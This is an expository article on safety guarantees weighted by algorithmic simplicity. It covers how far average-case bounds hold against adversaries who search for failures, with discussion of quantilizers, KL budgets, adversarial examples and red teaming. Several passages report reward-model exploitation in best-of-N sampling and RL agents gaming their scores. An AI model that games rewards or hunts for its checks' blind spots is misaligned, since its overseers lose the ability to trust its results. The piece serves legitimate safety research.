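# Safety guarantees weighted by simplicity, and adversaries who search for complex failures

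## What is a safety guarantee weighted by simplicity?

A safety guarantee for a learned system usually bounds how often the system fails, averaged over some distribution of inputs. A guarantee weighted by simplicity gives the most weight in this average to simple inputs, meaning those that a short computer program can produce. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s. Such averages describe ordinary use well, but they are much harder to interpret when someone is searching for inputs that make the system fail.

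Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone by recognising its owner's face, comes with an average guarantee. Apple's security guidance, *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, puts the probability that a random person in the population could unlock someone else's phone at less than one in a million. At that rate, up to about ten strangers in a city of ten million could unlock a given phone, and a thief who picks it up in a café is almost certainly not one of them. But the figure applies only to a random person. Apple says the probability is higher for twins and siblings who look like the user, and for children under 13, and it recommends a passcode for anyone concerned about this.

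People who test biometric systems treat chance matches and deliberate attacks as separate problems. In a "zero-effort impostor attempt", the impostor presents their own face or finger and hopes for a match. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an industry body's rules for certifying such systems, use that term for the ordinary error rate and have separate test procedures for presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a fake. A catalogue of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes how Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face recognition system or pass for another person. A one-in-a-million rate for zero-effort impostors puts no limit on how often frames like these succeed.

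### Average and worst-case guarantees

The failure set, F, is the set of inputs on which a given system misbehaves, by some stated test. For a phone with a face lock, F contains every face, mask or picture that opens the lock, other than the owner's face. The reference distribution, P, is the distribution over inputs that a guarantee assumes. For Apple's figure, P describes a random draw from the population. An average guarantee is a statement that P(F), the total weight of F under P, is at most some small number ε. A worst-case guarantee is a statement that F is empty, or that it contains no inputs from a stated class, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by less than a fixed amount.

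A tiny total weight can still cover an enormous number of failures. If a system's inputs are strings of 100 bits, all equally likely, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible inputs, so an average guarantee of one in a million permits more than 10^24 failing inputs. An adversary needs to find only one of them and can then submit it repeatedly, succeeding each time, even though ε remains correct for inputs drawn from P.

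Much also depends on which P the guarantee uses. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, give the example of Quicksort, a common sorting method. If all orderings of n items are equally likely, Quicksort takes an average number of steps proportional to n log n. In the worst case, the number is proportional to n², and the typical worst case is a list that is already sorted or nearly so. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, so the sorted one contributes almost nothing to the average. But Li and Vitanyi remark that the lists found in real computing are very likely to be sorted or almost sorted, so programmers run into this failure even without an adversary. Averaging under a distribution that gives regular inputs more weight, such as the universal distribution, would have exposed the problem.

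### Kolmogorov complexity

The universal distribution rests on a measure of how simple a string is. Both strings below have 64 bits.

| String | A description of it |
|---|---|
| 01010101 01010101 01010101 01010101 01010101 01010101 01010101 01010101 | "01", 32 times |
| 11010001 10010111 01001110 00101101 11001010 00111101 01100001 01110010 | the string itself, bit by bit |

The gap widens as the strings get longer. Two million bits of the first pattern still need only a one-line program, whereas two million coin flips almost certainly need a program of about two million bits. A string can also be simple without looking regular. Ten billion digits of π look random if one only counts how often each digit occurs, but Bédard (2025) points out in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that a sender can transmit a formula for π and let the receiver's computer calculate the digits.

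The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed general-purpose computer. K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the program may also read S, which could be the code of a system under attack. Simple strings are rare because there are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand therefore has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

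No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This second program consists of the first, a few instructions, and the number one million, which takes about 40 bits to write down. If its total length is less than a million bits, it has printed a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. If it is longer, replacing the million with a big enough number restores the contradiction, because a number's written length grows far more slowly than the number. Bédard presents this as the exact form of Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that nobody can describe in twenty syllables", a phrase that itself describes the number in fewer than twenty.

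Hutter (2007) notes in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that K can be approximated from above. One runs more and more programs for longer and longer and keeps the shortest that has printed x so far. That program's length can only fall, but there is no general way to know that it has stopped falling. File compressors give a cruder upper bound. So an engineer can sometimes show that a failing input is simple by giving a short program for it, but cannot in general confirm that an input that looks complex really is.

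### The universal distribution

The universal distribution, m, gives each string x a weight of about 2^(−K(x)), so each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. An input with a complexity of 20 bits weighs about one in a million, and one with a complexity of 300 bits weighs about 5 × 10^(−91). Two inputs of equal length can differ just as much. By Li and Vitanyi's estimate, ignoring constant factors, the number 2^1000 weighs about one in a hundred thousand, while a typical number of that length weighs about 10^(−301). MathWorld describes m(x) as the probability that a series of random coin flips begins with a program that makes a universal computer output x. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

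Weights can serve as probabilities only if they add up to at most one. To ensure this, the theory requires that no program be the beginning of another. We can assign to each program all the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits after the point begin with that program. A program of length k then receives an interval of length 2^(−k). Since no program begins another, these intervals don't overlap, and since they all fit between 0 and 1, their lengths add up to at most one, a result called Kraft's inequality. For instance, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 fill the whole interval, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Each string has its own shortest program, so the weights 2^(−K(x)) also sum to at most one.

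Bédard shows that without the condition, the weight of x is infinite, because some machine prints x whatever its input, and so programs of every length contribute the same amount to the sum. With the condition, the total weight of all outputs is below one, because some streams of bits never lead the machine to halt. The size of the gap depends on the machine. Li and Vitanyi assign the missing weight to an extra "undefined" outcome.

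A simplicity-weighted guarantee over inputs states that m(F), the total weight of the failing inputs F, is at most ε. This implies a limited worst-case guarantee, because no single member of F can weigh more than ε. If ε is 2^(−20), about one in a million, every failing input has a complexity of at least roughly 20 bits. F may contain any number of inputs above that threshold, as long as their total weight is at most ε.

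### The choice of programming language

K depends on the programming language, but Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, proved that switching between any two suitable universal languages changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, which is the same for all strings. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, explain the constant as the length of an interpreter. To run a Python program on a machine that accepts only Lisp, one can prepend a Python interpreter written in Lisp, which adds the same number of bits however long the program is.

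Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A few hundred bits hardly matter for the text of *War and Peace*, which has millions of letters, but they outweigh everything else for short strings. Kolmogorov called it meaningless to ask how much information the sequence 0110 conveys about 1100.

Safety figures tend to be small when measured in bits, since one in a million is only about 20 bits. Suppose that somebody proves m(F) ≤ 2^(−20) for one language, and that a second, equally reasonable language differs from it by up to 200 bits. Translation can multiply each weight by as much as 2^200, so the proof only guarantees m(F) ≤ 2^180 for the second language, which is true of any set. Contrived languages make the problem worse. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any given sequence, there is a machine on which that sequence has minimal complexity.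 *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes the reverse, a universal machine built so that a string of zeros is more complex than any other string of its length. A simplicity-weighted guarantee with small numbers therefore means little until its author names the language, and the author should choose that language before looking at the failures.

### Inputs, hypotheses and environments

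The guarantees so far assign weights to inputs. Learning theory also has guarantees that assign weights to the rules a learner might adopt, or to the sources that might be producing the data.

| What carries the weight | What the guarantee averages over | What an adversary may choose while it still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (m over inputs) | Inputs drawn from m | Any input simple enough to weigh more than ε |
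| Hypotheses (PAC-Bayes and Occam bounds) | New inputs from the source of the training data | The source, before training starts, but not the individual inputs |
| Environments (Solomonoff prediction) | The chance outcomes of the source, with errors added up over the whole sequence | Any source that a program can compute, though a complex one permits more errors |

Occam bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") assign every candidate rule a weight before the learner sees any data, often with larger weights for rules with short descriptions. They limit how far a rule's error on new examples can exceed its error on the training examples, and the limit is looser for rules with little weight. Simplicity here is a property of the rule, so the bound is the same whether the inputs the rule gets wrong are simple or complex.

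Solomonoff's method predicts the next symbol of a sequence by combining all the programs that could have produced the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. Hutter reports that its predictions converge rapidly to the truth on any computable sequence, which includes any computable sequence an adversary might choose. But the theorem limits only the total error, not when errors occur, so an adversary who cares about one particular moment may still succeed if the predictor makes a single error then.

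### What the adversary knows

An adversary who knows nothing about the system and cannot test it has to guess. If the adversary draws k guesses from P, the probability that at least one succeeds is at most k times ε. Apple keeps k small by requiring a phone's passcode after five failed matches.

An adversary with query access can submit inputs and observe the results. NIST calls this a black-box attack. When P(F) is one in a million, sampling from P finds a failure after about a million queries on average, which takes seventeen minutes at a thousand queries a second. Attackers can usually find failures faster than by sampling. If the system returns confidence scores, they can use them to estimate which changes to an input bring it closer to failure. If it returns only a final label, they can still take random steps along the boundary where the label changes.

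Full access means knowing the model's architecture, parameters and training data. An attacker with this access can calculate directly how each small change to the input affects the output. NIST calls these white-box attacks and says the main reason to study them is to test a system against worst-case adversaries. Many real attackers know only some of this, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Even an attacker who cannot query the target can build an input that makes another model fail, and that input often works on the target too. Attackers who tamper with the training data or the parameters add new members to F instead of searching for existing ones.

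### How common failures are, and how hard they are to find

Suppose a program misbehaves only when its input is one particular 128-bit key. Under the uniform distribution, the failure set F has weight 2^(−128). An adversary with query access would need on the order of 10^38 attempts to find the key. An adversary who can read the code finds it immediately if the programmer stored it in plain text, but gains almost nothing if the programmer stored only a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The weight of F is the same in each case, but the search cost, meaning the computation, trials or labour an adversary needs to find a member of F, ranges from trivial to hopeless. Similarly, the sorted list that slows Quicksort down is extremely rare among random orderings, but anyone can type one in. High weight does imply low search cost when the distribution is easy to sample, because sampling will then quickly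 turn up a failure.

In a 2016 online exchange with the computer engineer Wei Dai, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the right way to make the "density" of bad inputs precise is to measure how hard it is to find one. He wanted a system that behaves acceptably, with high probability, on every input distribution that is sufficiently easy to sample from. This guarantee is much stronger than an average guarantee, which covers one distribution, and is meant to be weaker than a worst-case guarantee. The proposal to reach it by repeatedly making bad inputs harder to find is called security amplification.

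Whether the target is weaker depends on what "easy" means. A program that only prints one failing input runs quickly, so if every fast program counts as an easy sampler, the target requires F to be empty. To allow failures that nobody could find, the definition has to count the work of discovering the program or limit the program's length. A limit on length makes simplicity matter again, because a short program cannot single out a complex input.

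Christiano was willing to assume adversaries no smarter than the best AI that available computing resources could produce, because a sufficiently powerful attacker could always break a system's physical security instead. Dai doubted that this assumption made the problem any easier. Dai knew of two ways to secure a computer system. One is to prove it secure, but it seemed very hard to define "not smarter than the best AI" in a form that a proof could use. The other is to find the weaknesses before the adversary does. Christiano thought the only viable option was adversarial training, with red teams that look for failures during development. Dai answered that a red team finds only the kinds of weakness it is able to find, and that an AI built with the same computing resources could have different abilities and find others.

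## How much selection can an average guarantee withstand?

An average guarantee still limits an adversary whose inputs resemble ordinary ones closely enough. Let Q be the distribution of the adversary's inputs, so that Q(F) is the probability that an input from the adversary makes the system fail. If the adversary always submits the same input, Q puts all its weight on that input. If P(F) ≤ ε, how large Q(F) can be depends on how far Q departs from P and on how we measure that departure.

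### The density ratio

The density ratio, M, is the largest value of Q(x)/P(x) over all inputs x. Every input then satisfies Q(x) ≤ M·P(x), and adding this up over the members of F gives

Q(F) ≤ M·P(F) ≤ Mε.

Suppose a system fails on one in a million inputs in ordinary use, and an adversary makes no input more than a thousand times as likely as it is in ordinary use. Then the system fails on at most one in a thousand of the adversary's inputs, regardless of which inputs cause failures.

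No stronger bound follows from M alone. An adversary who can recognise members of F can draw from P and discard everything else, which multiplies the probability of each failing input by 1/P(F) and makes every submission fail. The bound also gives no guarantee when Q includes inputs that P never produces, because M is then infinite. The printed eyeglass frames come close to this case, since hardly anyone in a random draw from the population wears them.

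### Picking the worst of many draws

An adversary may also draw N inputs from P, inspect them all and submit the one that seems most likely to cause a failure. This can succeed only if at least one of the N draws is in F, so the probability of success is at most Nε, the same limit as for N blind guesses, however well the adversary chooses. If the draws are independent and P(F) = ε, the probability that at least one is in F is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which is slightly lower than Nε. The Nε limit is a special case of the density-ratio bound, because picking one of N draws can make an input at most N times as likely.

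Developers of language models apply this kind of selection to their own systems. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The reward model may be accurate on average over the answers that the language model tends to write, but greatly overrate a few. Those few make up F, and choosing the highest score favours them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. As N grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. This happened although nobody wanted the system to fail, because optimising against an imperfect score was enough to select for the score's errors.

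### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) based a design for AI agents on the density ratio in *Quantilizers* (2016). An agent that picks whichever action its utility function rates highest will exploit any mistake in that function. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market that does so without regard to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead ranks actions by utility and draws at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution P, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under P, so M = 1/q. If q is 0.1, the expected unintended harm is at most ten times what it would be for actions drawn from P, and if q is 0.01, at most a hundred times.

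Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same density ratio has a better guarantee. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the theorem for a hidden penalty, where the designer knows only that the penalty's average under P is at most k. The expected loss can reach k times the density ratio if the whole penalty falls on the action whose probability the strategy raised most. If a strategy sometimes takes an action that has zero probability under P, its expected loss has no upper limit.

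The protection weakens when an agent acts repeatedly. Ten choices in a row, each from the top tenth, can make a particular sequence of actions 10^10 times as likely as under P. If the harm comes only from the whole sequence, a one-in-a-million guarantee for such sequences is worthless. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and MIRI adds that the method depends strongly on the choice of P.

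Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score given to the agent differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward when its real task was to move forward without falling. The quantilizers learned from 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations per task. Reinforcement learning agents that maximised the given score gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than these agents on the true objective. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also clearly better than plain imitation of the demonstrations at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's theorem. This result is consistent with the theorem, which limits the loss from hidden penalties but does not guarantee an improvement over P. Carey's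 agents also only approximated a true quantilizer.

### A budget of KL divergence

Many methods instead limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for instance to keep a trained agent close to an imitator of human behaviour. KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over inputs drawn from Q, measured in nats. A limit on this average still allows Q(x)/P(x) to be very large for some inputs if those inputs are rare under Q.

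To derive a bound, suppose an observer records only whether each input is in F. Throwing away the other details cannot increase the divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. Writing a for Q(F) and p for P(F), this means that

KL(Q‖P) ≥ a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

The sum a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a) is never below −ln 2, a value it reaches at a = 1/2. The term (1 − a) ln(1/(1 − p)) is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. What remains is KL(Q‖P) ≥ a ln(1/p) − ln 2. Since p ≤ ε,

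Q(F) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln 2) / ln(1/ε).

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the first inequality in reverse, to calculate how far a model must move from its starting point to solve a mathematics problem more often. For example, the model must move at least 6.2 nats to raise its probability of success from one in a million to one half.

The KL bound is weak because ε enters only through its logarithm. With a budget of one nat and ε at one in a million, it permits a failure rate of 12%. Making the system a thousand times more reliable lowers this only to 8%. A better proof would not help much, because with the same budget an adversary who knows F can submit a failing input about 9.5% of the time and draw ordinary inputs otherwise. The failing inputs have enormous ratios, but the adversary uses them seldom enough to stay within the budget. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning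 under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) discusses this limit. For very rare failures, the highest failure rate that a KL budget allows is close to the budget divided by ln(1/P(F)).

The average of the ratio Q(x)/P(x) itself, again over inputs drawn from Q, lies between these two measures. Huang and colleagues call this average the coverage coefficient, C, and prove that it limits how well any method can select answers with an imperfect reward model. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Q(F) ≤ √(Cε). The table compares budgets of similar size when ε is one in a million. A ratio of 2.72 corresponds to one nat.

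| Limit on the adversary | Bound on Q(F) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio never exceeds 2.72 | Mε | 2.7 in a million |
| The average ratio is at most 2.72 | √(Cε) | 1.6 in a thousand |
| The average logarithm of the ratio is at most 1 | (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/ε) | 12 in a hundred |

Anyone who reports that an agent has stayed "close" to a safe reference therefore has to specify the measure, because the same modest number can mean almost complete protection or very little, depending on the measure used.

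### Covering every simple adversary

Using any of these bounds requires knowing how far the adversary's distribution is from P. If the reference distribution is the universal distribution, m, knowing the length of the adversary's shortest description is enough.

Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, describe a construction that makes this plain. Call a distribution lower-semicomputable if some program can produce better and better estimates of each probability from below. This includes every distribution whose probabilities a computer can calculate. A program can list all the lower-semicomputable distributions as Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on, if the list may include some whose weights sum to less than one. Now give the nth a positive share α(n), with shares that add up to at most one, and mix them:

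m(x) = α(1)Q₁(x) + α(2)Q₂(x) + α(3)Q₃(x) + …

No term is negative, so m(x) is at least α(n)Qₙ(x), and the density ratio of Qₙ to m is at most 1/α(n). If distributions with short descriptions receive the larger shares, the mixture agrees with the earlier definition of m up to a constant factor. The density ratio is then at most 2^(K(Q) + O(1)), where K(Q) is the length of the shortest program that specifies Q, and O(1) stands for a number of bits that depends on the programming language but not on Q. It follows that

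Q(F) ≤ 2^(K(Q) + O(1)) · m(F).

Mathematicians say that m dominates Q. A proof that m(F) is at most 2^(−300) would guarantee that an adversary with a 200-bit description succeeds with probability at most 2^(−100), times the constant. The guarantee covers all adversaries whose descriptions are well under log₂(1/ε) bits, including those that nobody has thought of. The description must contain everything that shapes the adversary's choices, including stored data and knowledge of the target. Coin flips don't count toward the description's length, so a program that submits random strings is a simple adversary even though most of its submissions are complex.

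Li and Vitanyi also bound m from above, showing that m(x) is at most 100 times Q(x) in at least 99% of draws from Q. So for typical draws from a simple distribution, m(x) is not far above Q(x), and domination ensures that it is not far below. They conclude that m is the most meaningful reference when one knows only that some algorithm generates the inputs. Domination is also the main step in their proof that average running time under m is of the same order as the worst case.

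### Learning from simple examples

Domination has a constructive use in learning theory. In the PAC model, a learner sees examples labelled by an unknown rule and must, with high probability, find a rule that mislabels at most a small fraction of new examples. The standard model requires the learner to succeed for every possible source of examples. Blanc, Koch and colleagues point out in *Samplability Makes Learning Easier* (2026) that this includes sources that are intractable to sample from.

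Li and Vitanyi demanded less in *Learning simple concepts under simple distributions* (1991). They call a distribution simple if some lower-semicomputable distribution dominates it. The usual distributions of statistics are simple in this sense when their parameters have finite precision. Parekh and Honavar restate the main theorem in *Learning DFA from Simple Examples* (2001): a class of rules is learnable under m exactly when it is learnable under all simple distributions, provided that the training examples come from m. The useful direction, from m to any simple distribution Q, follows from the density-ratio bound. A learner who wants an error of at most ε under Q trains until the error under m is below ε/M. Since M does not grow with the size of the rule, a method that is efficient under m, meaning that the resources it needs grow only polynomially, remains efficient for Q.

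This makes some hard problems tractable, such as learning deterministic finite automata (DFAs), which are machines with a fixed number of states that read a string symbol by symbol and then accept or reject it. An efficient method for learning DFAs from arbitrary sources of examples could also be used to break the RSA cryptosystem efficiently. But Parekh and Honavar proved that when the examples come from m, a learner can efficiently identify any N-state DFA whose complexity is of order log N.

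The proof uses a set of roughly N² strings that is enough to distinguish the automaton from all others. Each of these strings is simple, because a short program can reconstruct the automaton from its description, generate the set and print the string at a given position. So each has a weight under m of at least 1/N^k for some constant k. After somewhat more than N^k draws, the learner has very probably seen them all, and a known algorithm then recovers the automaton exactly. The recovered automaton makes no errors on any string, so no adversary can find one.

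If the examples are drawn from a version of m conditioned on the automaton's description, the method works for all automata, including complex ones. But a string that encodes the entire automaton then also counts as a simple example, and a helpful teacher could use it to give the learner the answer. Parekh and Honavar discuss this problem as collusion.

The theorem is hard to use in practice, first because nobody can sample reliably from m. One can feed coin flips to a universal computer and wait for its output, but there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Second, the constant factor M can be enormous. For a distribution that takes 300 bits to describe, M may be as large as 2^300, or about 10^90, and the theorem may then require a correspondingly tiny error under m.

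### How many bits testing can certify

An adversary who knows F needs only about log₂(1/ε) bits to defeat the guarantee. Suppose that P(F) equals ε and that a short program can simulate draws from P with a pseudo-random generator. The simulated draws form a fixed, numbered list, and the first failing input will typically appear around position 1/ε. The adversary searches the list for the first failure and writes an attack program that contains only the simulator and the position of that failure. The program doesn't need to contain F or anything else the adversary used in the search. If ε is one in a million, the position takes about 20 bits to write down.

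The same limit applies under m, because F may contain an input with a complexity of about log₂(1/ε) bits, and a program of that length can print it. The domination bound reaches 1 at about the same length, so it can't be improved much. For similar reasons, a quantilizer is roughly as powerful as a perfect optimiser that must specify its choice in log₂(1/q) bits, or about seven bits when q is 0.01.

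Testing can certify very few bits. Suppose a tester draws a billion independent inputs from P and the system handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate were ε, the probability of this result would be (1 − ε)^1,000,000,000, which is below 5% when ε exceeds about three in a billion. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that P(F) is at most about three in a billion, or roughly 2^−28, which corresponds to 28 bits. If sampling is the only way to estimate rare failures, each further bit requires twice as many tests. A billion tests per second since the Big Bang would certify about 87 bits, fewer than are needed to store eleven characters of plain text at eight bits each.

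Against mild selection, 28 bits are enough to keep failures rare. An adversary who picks the worst of a thousand draws succeeds at most three times in a million, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 fails at most three times in ten million. But a one-kilobyte attack program has 8,000 bits. The domination bound for such a program is 2^(8,000 − 28), which is above 1 and therefore doesn't limit the probability of failure. To cover every program of that size, a tester would need more than 10^2408 clean tests, drawn from a distribution that nobody can sample reliably.

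These figures are upper bounds, and weak adversaries do not reach them. A one-kilobyte program that prints a poem has the same 8,000 bits and may never cause a failure. An adversary who always submits the same harmless photograph has an enormous density ratio but causes no failures. When a bound exceeds 1, the guarantee gives no protection against some conceivable adversary of that size, but real attackers may cause failures far less often.

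The constant hidden in O(1) also matters, because the choice of programming language can shift it by hundreds of bits. Even if a tester could draw from m, a 28-bit certificate might not provably cover even one adversary.

A tester can avoid the constant by mixing a finite list of adversaries instead of all possible ones. Suppose the tester collects a thousand programs that generate attacks and draws each test input from one of them at random. The density ratio of each program to the mixture is at most 1,000. If the system passes a billion such tests, each program on the list has a success rate of at most three in a million. A million clean tests of each program would show the same thing, so the mixture adds no evidence. For an attack that is not on the list, the certificate is useful only if the attack's inputs have a small density ratio to the mixture.

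## Are the failures that a search finds really complex?

When a program finds a failure, the input it prints cannot be much more complex than the program, the data it read and the random bits it used combined, because together these describe the input. Failures that look random may therefore not escape a simplicity-weighted guarantee, even though complex inputs weigh almost nothing under m.

A program that slows down sorting routines shows how large the difference can be. Quicksort picks one item, the pivot, compares the others with it, and then sorts the smaller and the larger items separately. *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (McIlroy, 1999) gives about 40 lines of C that construct a list that is slow to sort for almost any version of quicksort. The standard C routine compares items by calling a function that the user supplies, and McIlroy's program supplies one that makes up the items'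 values during the sort. At first no item has a value. When the routine compares two items without values, the program gives one of them a value above all those fixed so far, and it treats every item still without a value as larger. It tries to fix the pivot's value early, so that nearly all the remaining items turn out to be larger than the pivot and each round disposes of only a few.

McIlroy's 40-line program forced the sorting routine in Digital Unix to make about n²/4 comparisons to sort n items. For a million items, that is 250 billion comparisons, compared with roughly 25 million for a random list. A more careful routine by Jon Bentley still needed about 0.088n² comparisons. A typical ordering of a million items has a complexity of about 18.5 million bits. McIlroy's list has a complexity of at most some tens of thousands of bits, because anyone can recreate it from his program, the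 code of the sorting routine and the number of items.

### Complexity with and without the system

The same reasoning covers any attacker. Suppose that a program of a bits reads the system S, uses r random bits and prints the input x. Anyone who has S can recreate x from the program and a record of the random bits, so

K(x|S) ≤ a + r + O(1).

Without S, the description has to include the system as well:

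K(x) ≤ K(S) + a + r + O(1).

If S is a network with a billion 16-bit weights, K(S) may be as large as 16 billion bits. An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has only 1.2 million bits, so the second bound is no help. K(x) may be close to 1.2 million bits even when K(x|S) is only a few thousand.

An attacker who can only submit queries learns about S only through the replies, so the description can include the replies instead of S. If the attack uses 10,000 yes-or-no replies, starts from a blank image and uses no random bits, K(x) is at most 10,000 bits plus the length of the program. For a program of a few hundred bits, that total is under 1% of the image's length. If the attack starts from a photograph, the description must also include the photograph.

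Many attacks on image classifiers start from a photograph. In Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the network's error, then moves each value that way by the same small amount. One line of code describes the altered image, given the network, the photograph and its correct label. Without the network, describing the change to a picture of 32 by 32 pixels may require listing 3,072 plus or minus signs one at a time.

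*One Bit Matters* (2018) compared ordinary pictures from two standard collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, with versions altered by this method and others. The ordinary pictures had the lowest complexity on all four measures, including compressed size. Altered texts also measured as more complex than the originals. But these measures don't use the network S, so K(x|S) could still be very small for the altered inputs.

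Random bits can make a single input more complex, although they don't loosen the domination bound, which applies to an attacker's whole distribution. An attacker who submits random noise until something fails may end up with an input that is complex even given S. But this works only if a reasonable share of the random patterns cause failures. If so, a program that tests the patterns in numerical order will also find a failure, and the one it finds has a short description.

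Few inputs are simple in this sense, because there are few short programs to print them. Li and Vitanyi (1997), in *Average-Case Analysis Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that this counting argument still holds when a program may read any fixed side information. So F may consist mostly of complex inputs that no short deterministic attack will print.

An attacker gains little complexity by avoiding the most obvious failure. Dingle (2022), in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, considers a search that scores every candidate of size n in some set and ranks them. The set, the scoring function and the rank r together identify a candidate, so its complexity given n is at most the sum of their three complexities, plus a constant. Describing the millionth-best candidate this way takes only about 30 bits more than describing the best. Large sets often take few bits to specify, and "all strings of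 n bits" takes almost none.

The scoring function can take a lot of information to describe. Dingle's example is assigning n people to n jobs, where the function contains a table of n² numbers for how well each person suits each job. An attack on a neural network is similar, because the score depends on all the weights. Dingle also warns that an optimum of low complexity can look random. He expects this to be rare in nature, because the laws of physics that usually define an optimum are unlikely to contain a pseudo-random pattern generator, but a network's weights could contain one.

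### Average running time under the universal distribution

If the worst input has a short description, it has substantial weight under m. Li and Vitanyi used this fact in 1992 to prove that, for any algorithm that halts on every input, the average running time under m is of the same order as the worst-case running time.

Their example is Quicksort with a fixed rule for choosing pivots, such as always taking the first item. In a sorted list the first item is the smallest, so all the other items end up on the same side of the pivot, and Quicksort has to sort those n − 1 items in the same way. This takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons in total. For 1,000 items that is 499,500 comparisons, while the average over all orderings is about 11,000.

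Rarity alone makes a slow list only a little simpler than a typical one. The average number of steps over all orderings is of order n log n, so at most a fraction of order (log n)/n of the lists can take order n² steps. Describing a slow list by its position among the slow lists saves about log n − log log n bits, or 16 bits for a million items. Similarly, if a failure set contains one in a million equally likely inputs, an input from it is about 20 bits simpler than a typical input for someone who can list the set. The sorted list is far simpler than its rarity alone would make it, because it comes first in numerical order.

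The proof uses that observation to construct a distribution. Let t(x) be the running time on input x, T(n) the longest running time on any input of length n, and aₙ the total weight that m gives to inputs of length n.

1. For each n, let wₙ be the first input, in alphabetical order, with running time T(n). Define a distribution P that puts the whole weight aₙ on wₙ and none on other inputs of that length.
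2. A program can approximate P from below. It finds wₙ by running the algorithm on every input of length n, which is possible because the algorithm always halts, and it approximates aₙ by approximating m.
3. The universal distribution therefore dominates P, which gives m(wₙ) ≥ aₙ/c. The factor c is 2^(K(P) + O(1)) and does not depend on n.
4. The average running time at length n is the sum of m(x)t(x) over all inputs of that length, divided by aₙ. The term for wₙ alone is m(wₙ)T(n)/aₙ, which is at least T(n)/c.

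The average cannot exceed T(n), so the two differ by at most the factor c. By the same proof, average memory use under m is of the same order as the worst case.

In *malign measure による a priori measure の特徴づけについて*, Kobayashi (1992) identifies the essential fact, that wₙ holds at least a constant share of the weight at its length, and gives a shorter argument for it. Any program that prints a string of length n can be extended with a fixed piece of code that measures the string's length, searches for wₙ and prints wₙ instead. If the added code has d bits, every program that contributes to aₙ has a counterpart that contributes 2^(−d) times as much to the weight of wₙ. So wₙ has at least 2^(−d) of the total, up to a constant factor.

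A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Can noise have power?* independently found much the same result, also using Quicksort. The commenter reasoned that "the worst input of length n for this algorithm" already describes that input. If the algorithm's code has k bits, the description takes about k + log n bits, so the worst input has a probability of about 2^(−k)/n. This result is weaker than the theorem by a factor of n. Li and Vitanyi avoid that factor because every input of length n contains the information about its own length, which cancels when one compares inputs of equal length.

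The thread was about a dispute between the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson. Yudkowsky argued that worst-case analysis in effect assumes a superintelligent adversary who can read everything except the algorithm's random bits, and that programmers should instead work with the distribution of inputs they expect. Aaronson replied that computer scientists analyse the worst case because they seldom know the distribution. For deterministic algorithms, the theorem removes much of the difference between the two approaches, because someone who assumes only that simple inputs are more likely must also expect the worst case to occur at a constant rate.

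But the constant can be tiny. For Quicksort on a million items, the worst case is about 50,000 times the average over random orderings, ignoring constant factors. Sorted lists dominate the average under m only if their share of the weight exceeds one in 50,000, which requires that describing a sorted list take at most about 16 bits more than describing its length. This may be true in a language with a built-in command for counting. For an algorithm whose worst input takes 1,000 extra bits to describe, the theorem guarantees only that the average is at least 10^(−301) times the worst case. "The same order" therefore describes behavior as n grows without limit and gives a programmer no information about inputs of realistic size.

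### When an average guarantee excludes every failure

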